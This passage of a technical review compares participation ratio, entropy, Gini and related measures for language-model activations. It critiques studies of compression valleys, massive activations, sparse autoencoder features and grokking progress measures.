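The two references were also less independent than they seem, because the sample size largely set both. Dividing the reported PRs by their percentages gives shuffle references of roughly 205 to 225 for OLMo, Qwen and Llama, close to the ceiling of 239 for their 240 texts. Comparing a PR with references is still better than using a fixed threshold. Reblitz-Richardson had earlier treated any PR below 30 as low, but with 64 samples the ceiling is only 63, and healthy positions could fall below 30.

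### A valley that one token can create

Several studies have found that a prompt's representations occupy far fewer dimensions in a model's middle layers than in its first and last ones. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) attribute these "compression valleys" to massive activations. They build a matrix whose rows represent the tokens of one prompt, without subtracting the mean, and compute the entropy of its squared singular values. The exponential of this entropy is the order-1 count of dimensions.

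They prove that one very long row forces the matrix to have a dominant singular value. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the maximum of |Xv|² over all vectors v of length 1. Choosing v along the first token's vector gives a lower bound. The first row contributes M, and every other row contributes its squared length times the squared cosine of its angle to the first. Hence

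σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where α is the average squared cosine, weighted by squared length. The total of all the squared singular values is M + R, so the leading direction's share is at least (M + αR)/(M + R).

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then M is 10,000 times the squared length of an ordinary token's vector, and R is 999 times that squared length. The leading direction accounts for at least 90.9% of the total squared length, and the PR of the uncentred matrix is at most 1.21. These bounds hold even if the other 999 vectors point in unrelated directions.

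Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 mathematics problems through six models. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's activation vector and in the entropy had an average correlation of −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. The theorem makes a strong correlation almost inevitable once that vector is long enough, so the result shows that the vector gets that long in real models but not that the other tokens change.

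The ablations (experiments that remove part of a model) are more informative about the cause. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. That token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The attention sinks also disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations form in more than one stage, and the valley disappeared completely only when the researchers ablated every stage. In some models, the valley disappeared but the attention sinks remained.

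### Computation or an effect of one token?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless regard the valley as a stage of computation in which the model stops mixing information between tokens and works with a compressed representation. They point out that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations do best in the middle layers. But the entropy reflects very little about the other tokens once one token has nearly all of the total, so a low value does not establish that the prompt's content has been compressed.

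Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, also interprets the low point as computation. Across 14 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the eigenvalue version of the effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose. Eliasof concludes that models first compress the prompt and then compare the candidate answers. Eliasof subtracts the mean over each prompt's tokens but does not mention excluding the first token.

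To check whether long vectors cause the minimum, Eliasof divided each centred token vector by its length. The minimum remained in 91.3% of cases, compared with 99.97% before. Subtracting the mean before rescaling weakens this evidence against the one-token explanation. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the first vector is 1,000 times as long as the others. The mean is then about 10 times as long as an ordinary token's vector and points in nearly the same direction as the first. Subtracting it leaves the 99 ordinary vectors almost parallel, and dividing them by their lengths does not change their directions. A better check would drop the first token before subtracting the mean.

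Other details in the study fit the one-token explanation. The layer with the minimum did not move when Eliasof reworded the prompt, or when a neutral instruction to inspect the options replaced the instruction to choose one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum was at about 11% of the depth, which corresponds to the output of the fourth of 28 layers. Sun and colleagues found that the feed-forward blocks of the fourth and fifth layers introduce this model's massive activations. (Eliasof sampled only nine depths for that figure, so the match is approximate.)

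Eliasof's interventions show that the compressed region affects the answer. Keeping only the strongest quarter of the token directions there lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. However, random noise of the same size disrupted the later structure about as much, so the damage does not establish that the answer depends on the low-rank structure itself.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted how many principal components were needed to explain up to 95% of the variance in activations at word positions in ordinary sentences. The count collapsed in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia but declined gradually in Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2. The collapses coincided with outlier coordinates. Activations reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Classifiers could still identify a word's grammatical form, such as its tense, with high accuracy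 from the layers where the count collapsed. A few components can therefore account for nearly all the variance while useful information remains in the rest.

A model also doesn't seem to need the valley in entropy to perform well. Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, trained a language model with 2 billion parameters whose middle layers are narrower than its outer ones. Entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers of a standard model with the same number of parameters, but not in those of the narrowed model, which also had a slightly lower loss (2.726 compared with 2.751). The comparison of entropies is imperfect because the researchers included coordinates that the narrow layers pass along unchanged.

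These results suggest that much of the drop in the published curves comes from one token, at least in models with strong massive activations. The remaining tokens may also become more alike in the middle layers. A researcher can test this by removing the sink tokens, centring the others and recomputing the PR.

### Choices that a researcher must report

Researchers often say they "centred" the activations without specifying which tokens they averaged over. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) notes that massive activations vary little from one input to another. Subtracting the mean therefore removes a nearly constant outlier almost completely if the rows of the table are the first tokens of many prompts, but not if they are all the tokens of all the prompts. Suppose one token in a thousand has the value 1,000 in a coordinate that is otherwise zero, while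 999 other, uncorrelated coordinates each have variance 1. After centring over all tokens, the outlier coordinate has a variance of 999 and the PR is about 4, compared with 999 without the outlier tokens.

The choice of which tokens to exclude therefore matters as much as the centring. Excluding tokens by fixed position, such as the first token, may not be enough, because delimiters can also have massive activations. McClendon and colleagues instead identify the sink in each model as the position with the largest activations. They also found that the outlier coordinates differ between training runs. Three runs of Pythia-410M had no coordinate in common among their top three, so a list of coordinates from one run can't be reused for another.

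Researchers must also say whether each row is the last token of a text or an average over its tokens. For the content of the same requests, Reblitz-Richardson reports PRs of 97 for the last token and 27 for the average in Llama, 63 and 40 in OLMo, and 42 and 33 in Qwen. Averaging may give lower values because it cancels variation between tokens. The choice also affects how well information can be read from the activations. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) identified an answer that a model had been told to conceal with 85% accuracy using the last token of each option, 79% using the average and 53% using the first token.

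A paper should report both raw and standardized results. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, does so in an appendix. Its main measurements hardly differ between the two versions, so readers can see that outliers did not produce them.

### What standardizing costs

Standardizing turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix, in which every coordinate has variance 1. This keeps high-variance outliers from dominating the estimate, but it also gives coordinates that barely vary the same weight as active ones. For example, if a layer has 768 uncorrelated units, of which 20 have variance 1 and the other 748 carry only faint noise with variance 0.0001, standardizing raises the PR from about 20 to 768.

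Standardizing each unit to unit variance makes the participation ratio (PR) depend on the basis, whereas the raw PR does not change under rotation. For example, two uncorrelated units with variances 9 and 1 have a raw PR of 1.22 and a standardized PR of 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two units with variance 5 each and a correlation of 0.8. The raw PR is still 1.22, but the standardized PR drops to 1.22.

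In a study of training, standardizing each checkpoint separately would hide changes in the relative variance of uncorrelated coordinates. Dividing every checkpoint's activations by the standard deviations from one reference checkpoint would preserve those changes, but an outlier that grew after the reference checkpoint would dominate the estimate again.

A researcher can instead remove only the most extreme coordinates. To check the results of standardizing, Reblitz-Richardson removed every coordinate with more than 5% of the variance, and the two methods sometimes gave conflicting results. One test measured the extent to which the direction associated with refusal lies within a subspace associated with moral content. After standardizing, the direction scored 0.20, above the controls at 0.10. With the outliers removed, it scored 0.21, well below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. In such cases,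 Reblitz-Richardson advises changing the prompt format or the token position, because neither method can be trusted.

### The case for keeping the outliers

In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue against treating outlier coordinates as artefacts. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. Removing the most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered the average accuracy of Qwen-3-8B from 73.3% to 22.0%, about what guessing would give. Removing the hundredth most damaging one lowered it by 1.3 points. Most of the damaging coordinates had large activations, since the top 100 by size included 89% of the ten most damaging.

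Some of these coordinates also respond to meaning. In Gemma-2-2B, coordinate 1046 is most active on numbers and mathematical symbols, and coordinate 334 on words that name the topic, such as "biology" in a biology question. If such a coordinate accounts for much of the variance, a low raw PR correctly describes the model's activity, and standardizing hides that the model relies on a few axes.

Deleting a constant that later layers depend on would also make accuracy collapse, so the accuracy results alone do not settle the matter. Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations work much like such constants. They also found that changing a model's normalization layers can suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text.

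Coordinate 334 has both an outlier spike and a response to the topic. On one biology question, its average activation was 2,048 at the marker token that opens the text, 147 at "biology" and about 130 at several other words. Deleting the coordinate would remove both the spike and the response. Leaving out the opening token removes the spike but keeps the response, so it is the better first step, with standardizing as a second check.

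## Participation ratio compared with Gini and other sparsity measures

An activation vector is sparse when a few of its entries hold most of the total, for example because it has outlier coordinates or because only a few units respond to an input. Engineers, economists and neuroscientists have devised many measures of sparsity. Several are the participation ratio in another form, while others, such as the Gini index, can rank two vectors in the opposite order from the participation ratio. All of them use a vector's entries rather than the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, so they depend on the choice of basis.

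### Formulas and identities

Take a vector with n entries and let c₁ to cₙ be their absolute values. The participation ratio of these values is

PR_abs = (c₁ + … + cₙ)² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²).

This differs from 1/IPR, because the inverse participation ratio (IPR) squares the entries before taking shares:

IPR = (c₁⁴ + … + cₙ⁴) / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)².

Five other scores are common:

- The count of active units is the number of entries above a threshold ε.
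- Treves–Rolls sparseness, named after the neuroscientists Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, is a = (Σcᵢ/n)² / (Σcᵢ²/n).
- The Hoyer measure is (√n − Σcᵢ/√(Σcᵢ²)) / (√n − 1).
- Kurtosis, for entries that average zero, is (Σcᵢ⁴/n) / (Σcᵢ²/n)².
- The Gini index is Σ(2k − n − 1)c₍ₖ₎ / (nΣcᵢ), where c₍₁₎ to c₍ₙ₎ are the same values sorted from smallest to largest.

Three of these reduce to a participation ratio. In Treves–Rolls sparseness, the factors of n combine to leave a = PR_abs/n. In the Hoyer measure, the sum divided by the Euclidean length is the square root of PR_abs, so

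Hoyer = (√n − √PR_abs) / (√n − 1).

The kurtosis simplifies to n × IPR. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which is why the IPR of random weights was about 3/n.

For a layer of fixed width, PR_abs, Treves–Rolls sparseness and the Hoyer measure always rank vectors in the same order of sparsity, so a paper that reports all three has no more evidence than if it reported one. A low Treves–Rolls value means a sparse vector, but a low Hoyer value means a dense one. The Gini index depends on the ranks of the entries and isn't a function of either participation ratio.

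The kurtosis reported by statistical software may not equal n × IPR, because most packages subtract the mean of the entries first, and many also subtract 3 so that a Gaussian scores zero. For five ones and five zeros, n × IPR is 2, but the kurtosis after subtracting the mean is 1.

A long vector of independent Gaussian noise has a Treves–Rolls sparseness of 0.64, a Hoyer measure of 0.20 and a Gini index of 0.41. Values close to these are therefore not evidence that a network has learned a sparse code.

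Researchers must also say whether they apply the formulas across units or across inputs. The formulas measure how many units respond to an input when applied to all units for that input, and how selective a unit is when applied to that unit's activations across all inputs. If one unit out of 100 is always equally active and the rest are silent, each input's activation vector is as sparse as possible, but the active unit isn't selective at all.

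### Six criteria for a sparsity measure

Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. The first four criteria come from economists' work on wealth inequality, with vector entries in place of each person's wealth.

- Robin Hood: moving some of a larger entry to a smaller one, without making the smaller one overtake it, lowers sparsity.
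- Scaling: multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Rising tide: adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity, unless the entries are already equal.
- Cloning: joining the vector to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- Bill Gates: once an entry is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity.
- Babies: adding an entry of zero raises sparsity.

Among the fifteen measures, only the Gini index met all six. The Hoyer measure failed only cloning. The table shows their results for the measures discussed here, plus two rows derived from the formulas that were not in their comparison.

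| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hoyer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| IPR | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Number of zeros | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Number of entries up to ε | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| n × IPR | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
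| 1 − PR_abs/n | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Hurley and Rickard define kurtosis without the factor n, which makes it identical to the IPR. Duplicating a vector doubles the sum of fourth powers and quadruples the squared sum of squares, so the IPR halves, although the cloning criterion requires it to stay the same. Adding a zero leaves the IPR unchanged, although the babies criterion requires an increase. Multiplying the IPR by n satisfies both criteria.

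The IPR still fails the Robin Hood criterion because it squares the entries. Hurley and Rickard give the example of (0.3, 1, 2) and (0.31, 0.99, 2). Moving 0.01 from the middle entry to the smallest makes the vector more equal, but the IPR rises from 0.656 to 0.659. The transfer keeps the sum of the entries the same but lowers the sum of their squares, so the unchanged entry of 2 makes up a larger share of that sum of squares. The IPR does satisfy the criterion if the quantity transferred is squared amplitude, as for a wave in physics.

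Dividing PR_abs by n helps in the same way as multiplying the IPR by n. Cloning doubles both PR_abs and n, which leaves the ratio unchanged, while adding a zero increases only n, which lowers the ratio. A Robin Hood transfer lowers the sum of squares and raises the ratio. This ratio is Treves–Rolls sparseness, so 1 minus Treves–Rolls sparseness meets all six criteria. The Gini index came first among the fifteen measures that Hurley and Rickard chose, but it is not the only measure that meets all six.

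Only Robin Hood, scaling and cloning need checking, because together they imply the other three criteria. Hurley and Rickard prove that Robin Hood and scaling together imply Bill Gates, and that adding cloning implies babies. Robin Hood and scaling also imply the rising tide. Adding a constant and then rescaling to the original total moves every entry the same fraction of the way towards the average, and a series of transfers from above-average to below-average entries has the same effect.

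The published table therefore contains a mistake. It lists the ratio of Euclidean length to total, which is 1/√PR_abs, as satisfying Robin Hood and scaling but not the rising tide, and that combination is impossible. For (1, 3, 5) the ratio is 0.657, and adding 0.5 to each entry lowers it to 0.637, as the rising tide criterion requires.

Whether cloning should change a measure depends on the purpose, and Hurley and Rickard concede that the point is arguable for some applications. A count of participants should double when the population does, as the raw PR does. Comparing layers of different widths requires a measure that cloning leaves unchanged, or nearly so. The Hoyer measure changes with width, but only slightly among wide layers. For a vector with half its entries equal and nonzero and the other half zero, it is 0.43 with 10 entries, 0.38 with 20 and 0.30 with 1,000.

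The babies criterion causes a different problem when networks contain dead units, which never respond to anything. If a vector of 100 entries has a Gini index of 0.5, appending 900 zeros raises the index to 0.95 but leaves PR_abs unchanged. The Gini index would therefore make a dictionary with many unused entries look much sparser than a compact one, even if the entries in use behaved identically.

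The count of active units fails most of the criteria because it ignores how large the active entries are. It is still useful after a ReLU, which produces exact zeros. Without exact zeros, the count depends on the choice of ε, and Hurley and Rickard consider a strict count of nonzero entries useless when there is noise.

The IPR meets most of the criteria but can be awkward to follow through training, because it stays low until few units are active. If m entries are equal and the rest are zero, the IPR is 1/m. In a layer of 1,000 units, going from 1,000 active units to 100 raises the IPR only from 0.001 to 0.01, whereas going from 10 to 1 raises it from 0.1 to 1. Hurley and Rickard saw this in a simulation with entries of zero and one, where the score stayed low until the vector was already very sparse. For such vectors, the Gini index and 1 − PR_abs/n both equal the fraction of entries that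 are zero, so they can differ only when the active entries vary in size.

### A case where Gini and PR disagree

Vectors A and B have ten entries each. A has one entry of 9 and nine entries of 1, so the 9 is half the total. B has five entries of 1 and five of 0.

| Measure | A | B | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR_abs | 3.6 | 5 | A |
| Treves–Rolls | 0.36 | 0.5 | A |
| Hoyer | 0.58 | 0.43 | A |
| IPR | 0.81 | 0.2 | A |
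| Gini | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Nonzero entries | 10 | 5 | B |
| Exponential entropy of shares | 6 | 5 | B |

At a fixed length, both the Gini index and the Hoyer measure meet every criterion that applies, yet they rank A and B in opposite orders. The criteria allow this because the Robin Hood rule ranks two vectors only when equalizing transfers can turn one into the other. Such transfers can't turn A into B, because they would have to reduce entries of 1 to zero, or B into A, because they would have to create an entry with half the total.

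Economists draw this situation as two crossing curves. Each curve plots the share of the total held by the smallest tenth of the entries, the smallest two tenths, and so on. The smallest half holds 28% of the total in A and none of it in B, but the smallest nine tenths hold 50% in A and 80% in B. The Gini index is twice the area between such a curve and the diagonal that represents equality. All measures that satisfy Robin Hood and scaling give the same order when two curves don't cross, but when they do, the order depends on how much weight the measure gives to each part of the vector.

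Moving a small amount between two entries changes the Gini index in proportion to the difference in their ranks. The same transfer changes the sum of squares, and therefore PR_abs, in proportion to the difference in their sizes. In a wide layer, most units are weak and a few strong ones contribute most of the sum of squares, so a transfer between two weak units can change the Gini index noticeably while barely changing PR_abs.

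Suppose a layer has 10 strong units with activation 10 and 990 weak units with activation 0.1. The two groups have almost equal total activation, 100 and 99. In one possible reorganization, half the weak units drop to 0 and the other half double. In another, one strong unit rises to 91 and the other nine fall to 1 each.

| State of the layer | PR_abs | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.2 | 0.49 |
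| Half the weak units silent, half doubled | 38.8 | 0.74 |
| One strong unit takes over | 4.8 | 0.50 |

The Gini index barely changes when one strong unit takes over, and PR_abs barely changes when 495 weak units go silent. Tracking both is therefore a good way to look for hidden change, provided the weak activations are signal. If they are noise, the Gini index will mostly reflect that noise.

### Sparsity as a sign of difficulty

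Language model researchers have used several of these scores to study how a model responds to unfamiliar input. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined the final layer's output vector. They made tasks harder in four ways: higher-level mathematics problems, more answer options, statements that contradict what the model learned in training, and longer texts. The vector became sparser in each case.

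The experiment with answer options is the cleanest because the question itself stays the same. It added five or ten plausible wrong answers to ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. In Qwen2.5-3B, five measures shifted towards greater sparsity in nearly every subject. Two were top-k energies, the shares of the sum of squares held by the largest 5% and 10% of entries. The others were the Hoyer measure, the mean absolute activation, and a quantity the paper calls effective rank.

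The name "effective rank" is misleading here because it refers to the exponential of the entropy of one vector's squared entries, divided by the vector's length, whereas Roy and Vetterli's effective rank comes from the singular values of a matrix. The mean absolute activation is not a sparsity measure by Hurley and Rickard's standard, because halving every activation halves it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on scale and use the measure only as a supplement. The other four measures all summarize how concentrated the same vector is, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. The paper defines the Gini index, which could have given a different result, but does not include it among the five measures in this experiment.

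The strength of the relationship depends heavily on averaging. Across the five difficulty levels of the MATH-500 benchmark, the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy and its top-10% energy was −0.915. On DeepMath-103K, a much larger set of problems with difficulty ratings, the correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was 0.13 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.27 for one with 1.5 billion, so difficulty accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variance. In layer 8 of the smaller model, the correlation was negative, at −0.09. Average sparsity may well shift with difficulty, but the sparsity of a single vector is a poor guide to how hard a problem is.

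Two measures in the paper also disagree about which vectors are sparser. Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B questions after either related or irrelevant context, such as the colour of a mango after a sentence about bananas or one about Canada's capital. The irrelevant context gave a higher top-5% energy (0.582 compared with 0.572), which indicates sparser vectors, but also a higher effective rank (0.676 compared with 0.672), which indicates denser ones. Both differences are small. The printed effective ranks cannot come from the stated formula, since vectors with 57% of their energy in 5% of the entries could not average above about 0.5. They may be entropies divided by their maximum, which would put individual vectors in the same order as the stated formula.

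Jin and colleagues also measured sparsity during training. They trained transformers from scratch on an artificial network of facts and tested them on facts from the training set and on facts that required combining rules. Only in the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, did harder questions consistently give sparser vectors, and even there the differences were slight. After 2,500 steps, the top-5% energy was 29.6% for memorized facts and 30.1% for the hardest test, while accuracy was 81% and 38%, respectively.

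In that model, top-5% energy on a fixed set of training examples rose from about 0.275 to 0.318 by around step 1,300, then fell back to 0.278 by step 5,000. Over the same 5,000 steps, accuracy rose from near 10% to about 75%. Jin and colleagues interpret the rise in top-5% energy as the model selecting useful features and the fall as it spreading information over a broader set of them. A vector of independent Gaussian entries has a top-5% energy of 0.279, so by this measure the trained model's vectors were no sparser than noise. They were also almost exactly as sparse as before training. The temporary rise may reflect a real change in the network, but comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss it.

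The practical benefit they report is modest. When they used top-k energy to choose worked examples of matching difficulty for the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B solved 383 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 (76.6%), compared with 376 (75.2%) when an existing method chose the examples.

### Twenty-three scores for dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides another set of axes for measuring concentration. It is a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will have one clear meaning. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* by Liu and Deng (2026) aims to judge features from the model's weights alone. Multiplying a feature's output direction by the model's output matrix gives each token in the vocabulary a score for how strongly the feature promotes it. A feature that strongly promotes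 "cold", "freezing" and "chilled" probably has a clear meaning.

Liu and Deng defined 23 candidate metrics for these scores. Some compare the spelling or meaning of the highest-scoring tokens. Others, including entropy, the Gini index and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), measure concentration. They computed the rank correlations among all 23 over the features of one SAE, trained on layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, and found clusters of metrics that largely duplicated one another. They kept similarity of spelling, similarity of meaning, and the entropy over the 100 highest-scoring tokens. Averaged over layers, the absolute rank correlations between these three ranged from 0.53 to 0.69.

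The participation ratio was not on the list, but the coefficient of variation (CV) takes its place. For k positive scores,

PR = k / (1 + CV²),

so ranking features by one is the same as ranking them by the other in reverse. Any rank correlation that Liu and Deng found for the coefficient of variation holds for the PR of the same scores, with the sign flipped.

Unlike the entropy of ordinary shares, Liu and Deng's entropy fails the scaling criterion because they convert scores to shares with a softmax, which exponentiates each score before dividing by the total. Scores of 1 and 0 become shares of 0.73 and 0.27, but doubling the scores to 2 and 0 gives 0.88 and 0.12. A feature with a longer output direction would therefore seem more concentrated. Liu and Deng normalize each direction first, and note that without this step nearly all the entropies fall near the maximum.

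A feature counted as semantic if it passed thresholds on all three metrics, and about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models did. Labels from a language model given only each feature's top five tokens matched these well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That figure overstates the agreement across all features, because the test included only those that passed all three thresholds or failed all three.

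Liu and Deng found stronger support by switching off single features and measuring the change in the model's score for the token that each feature most promotes. The median change in each layer was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and at most 0.13 for non-semantic features of similar strength. This supports the three metrics together, but it doesn't show that entropy is better than the Gini index or the PR, because Liu and Deng didn't repeat the test with those measures.

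### Counting features by entropy

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. The eigenvalue PR cannot detect this, because a layer of N neurons has at most N directions of variance. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, therefore count features in an SAE's dictionary. They add up the activation of each dictionary entry over many inputs, divide by the total for all entries to get its share pᵢ, and compute

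F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is the number of effective features, a Hill number of order 1. If F/N is above 1, this is taken to mean that the layer uses superposition.

They tested the method on 100 toy networks that squeeze 20 input features through 5 neurons and try to reconstruct them. The networks differed in how rarely each feature was active, which determines how much superposition they learn. The weights of such small networks show directly which features overlap, so the researchers could use them to calculate reference values. They then trained an SAE with 40 dictionary entries on 10,000 activation vectors from each network. Estimates from the SAE's activations correlated with the reference values at 0.94. An older measure based on the size of the weights also worked on the toy networks' weights but failed on the SAE's, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the reference values ranged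 from 1 to 4.

A high correlation shows that F ranks networks well, but F could still give the wrong number of features. Some evidence on the absolute number comes from transformers that reverse a sequence of digits. With 45 dimensions, a transformer compiled from a hand-written program and one trained from scratch each used about 12 effective features. When the researchers compressed the compiled model's activations, it kept working until the number of dimensions approached the number of effective features, and its performance collapsed when they compressed it further.

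Bereska and colleagues chose entropy over the participation ratio for several reasons, but they did not compare the two in an experiment. In coding theory, the exponential of entropy is the number of equally common symbols that would need the same average code length. The PR has no such interpretation. They also argue that squaring activations would give outliers too much weight. The choice of measure can change which of two sets of activations has more effective features. If A and B from the earlier example were the total activations of ten dictionary entries, F would be 6 for A and 5 for B, while the PR would be 3.6 for A and 5 for B.

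Two of their other arguments are weaker. They list properties that are supposed to make entropy the only principled choice, such as the rule that entropies add for independent sets of features. The logarithm of the PR follows this rule too, which is why the PRs of two independent angles multiplied. They also reject eigenvalues because the covariance of SAE activations supposedly has at most N nonzero ones. They overlook the SAE's ReLU, which can raise the number above N. For example, a single neuron with the values −1, 0 and 1 can feed two dictionary entries, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, and the covariance of those entries has two nonzero eigenvalues. Even if the limit of N held, they could have applied the PR formula directly to the shares pᵢ instead of to eigenvalues.

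### The drop during grokking

Bereska and colleagues also tracked F in a small network as it learned addition modulo 53. The network had 48 hidden neurons and trained on 40% of the 2,809 pairs for 25,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 250 steps. F dropped sharply when the network began to generalize. They attribute the drop to the network replacing many overlapping features, which it had used to store individual answers, with a compact method of addition.

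The local learning coefficient, computed for comparison, estimates a model's complexity from how quickly the loss rises when random noise disturbs the weights. It declined smoothly instead of dropping suddenly. Over the run, the two measures had a correlation of 0.91 (p < 0.001). The p-value overstates the evidence, because successive checkpoints of one network are not independent, and any two quantities that fall during training will be correlated.

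The result comes from a single random seed, without a negative control. The drop coincided with the rise in test accuracy, so it gave no early warning, but it does show that activity became concentrated in fewer dictionary entries when the network generalized.

The SAE could have contributed to that drop. Its training balances accurate reconstruction against a penalty on total activation. Bereska and colleagues tested how this balance affects F in a network of 64 hidden neurons that learned three small logic tasks. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as they enlarged the dictionary, but with a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing because the SAE split single features into ever finer pieces. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing F only between SAEs with identical settings.

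Training SAEs with identical settings may not make checkpoints comparable. If every activation in a network halves, the squared reconstruction error falls to a quarter but the penalty falls only to half, so the penalty doubles relative to the error. The SAE may then keep fewer features even though the network's representation has changed only in size. Weight decay, which Bereska and colleagues used in the grokking run, can shrink activations in this way. Rescaling each checkpoint's activations to the same average length before training the SAE would remove this effect. Training several SAEs per checkpoint would show how much F varies for the same network.

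## Tests on networks that generalize late

Bereska and colleagues saw the number of effective features drop during grokking, but they had only one network and no comparison run that failed to generalize. Grokking allows stricter tests. Test accuracy shows when the network generalizes, so researchers can check whether a measure changed before, during or after that point. On modular addition, theory predicts what the final solution looks like, which provides an independent way to check that the network reorganized. Negative controls are also easy to obtain, because some networks memorize their training pairs and never generalize.

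A measure can be useful for studying networks that generalize late in four ways, and success at one is not evidence of success at the others. It can predict generalization, if it changes before test accuracy does and stays steady in runs that never generalize. It can show when an internal change happens that the accuracy curves don't reveal. It can confirm, without test data, that a trained network generalizes. Or it can help explain grokking, as this late generalization is called, in which case forcing the measure to change should make the network generalize earlier or later.

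### An alarm that also goes off in failed runs

The idea of using internal measures to detect progress before test accuracy improves dates back to at least 2022, when Barak and colleagues introduced "progress measures" for networks learning parity tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer adds numbers using a few Fourier frequencies. They divided its training into memorization, the formation of the generalizing method, and a cleanup that removes what the network had memorized. Doshi and colleagues then found that the inverse participation ratio (IPR) over Fourier frequencies rises during grokking.

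In February 2026, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gave a reason for the rise in IPR, based on a network with 512 hidden neurons trained on three quarters of the pairs for p = 23. At first, the pressure to reduce the loss makes the network memorize. All the frequencies in a neuron grow, and those that start large and well aligned between the input and output weights grow fastest. In the second stage, weight decay prunes the weaker frequencies while the dominant one keeps growing, and the test loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy towards 100%. A rising IPR directly reflects this pruning, but the IPR might also rise in a network that fails to generalize.

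Mehendale and Chopra trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 97, from 30 random starts. In 29 of these runs, test accuracy reached 95%, their threshold for the onset of grokking. Their controls were the remaining run and six with weaker weight decay, all of which memorized the training pairs without generalizing. They also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Fifteen MLPs learned addition, and five trained on shuffled labels, which have no rule to generalize.

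They counted an alarm whenever a measure rose more than three standard deviations above its average over a baseline period at the start of training. The table gives the results for the first 15 transformer starts, with a baseline of 5,000 steps.

| Measure | Alarm before onset, successful runs | Alarm in failed runs | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier IPR, transformer embedding | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
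| IPR of singular values, transformer | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 1,625 |
| Fourier IPR, MLP | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| Length of the gradient, MLP | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |

The IPR triggered an alarm in every run, whether or not the network later generalized. In the MLP, the alarm came almost as soon as the baseline period ended, however long that period was, so the lead time reflects only when the researchers started checking for alarms.

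The length of the gradient appears to pass the test, but this was the only success among 63 combinations of measure, baseline and threshold that Mehendale and Chopra tried on the MLP, and they call the result exploratory. With a baseline of 2,500 steps, the measure gave alarms in all five failed runs, and with 10,000 steps it gave an early alarm in only 3 of the 15 successful ones.

This tests the inverse participation ratio (IPR) as a warning of change, and the IPR may still be able to confirm a change. An alarm set at three standard deviations detects any steady drift, however small. The level of the IPR is more informative, since Doshi and colleagues showed by removing neurons that those with a high IPR do the addition.

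Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Progress Measures* that measures of this kind mostly track what weight decay does once the training loss is near zero. In their analysis, weight decay spaces the numbers evenly in the embedding, the table that gives the network a vector for each number. Even spacing is not enough for grokking, because the choice of training pairs sets an upper limit on test accuracy. This is consistent with the false alarms, where order grows inside a network that never generalizes. But weight decay can't be the full explanation, because the MLP in Mehendale and Chopra's experiments generalized at about the same step with or without it.

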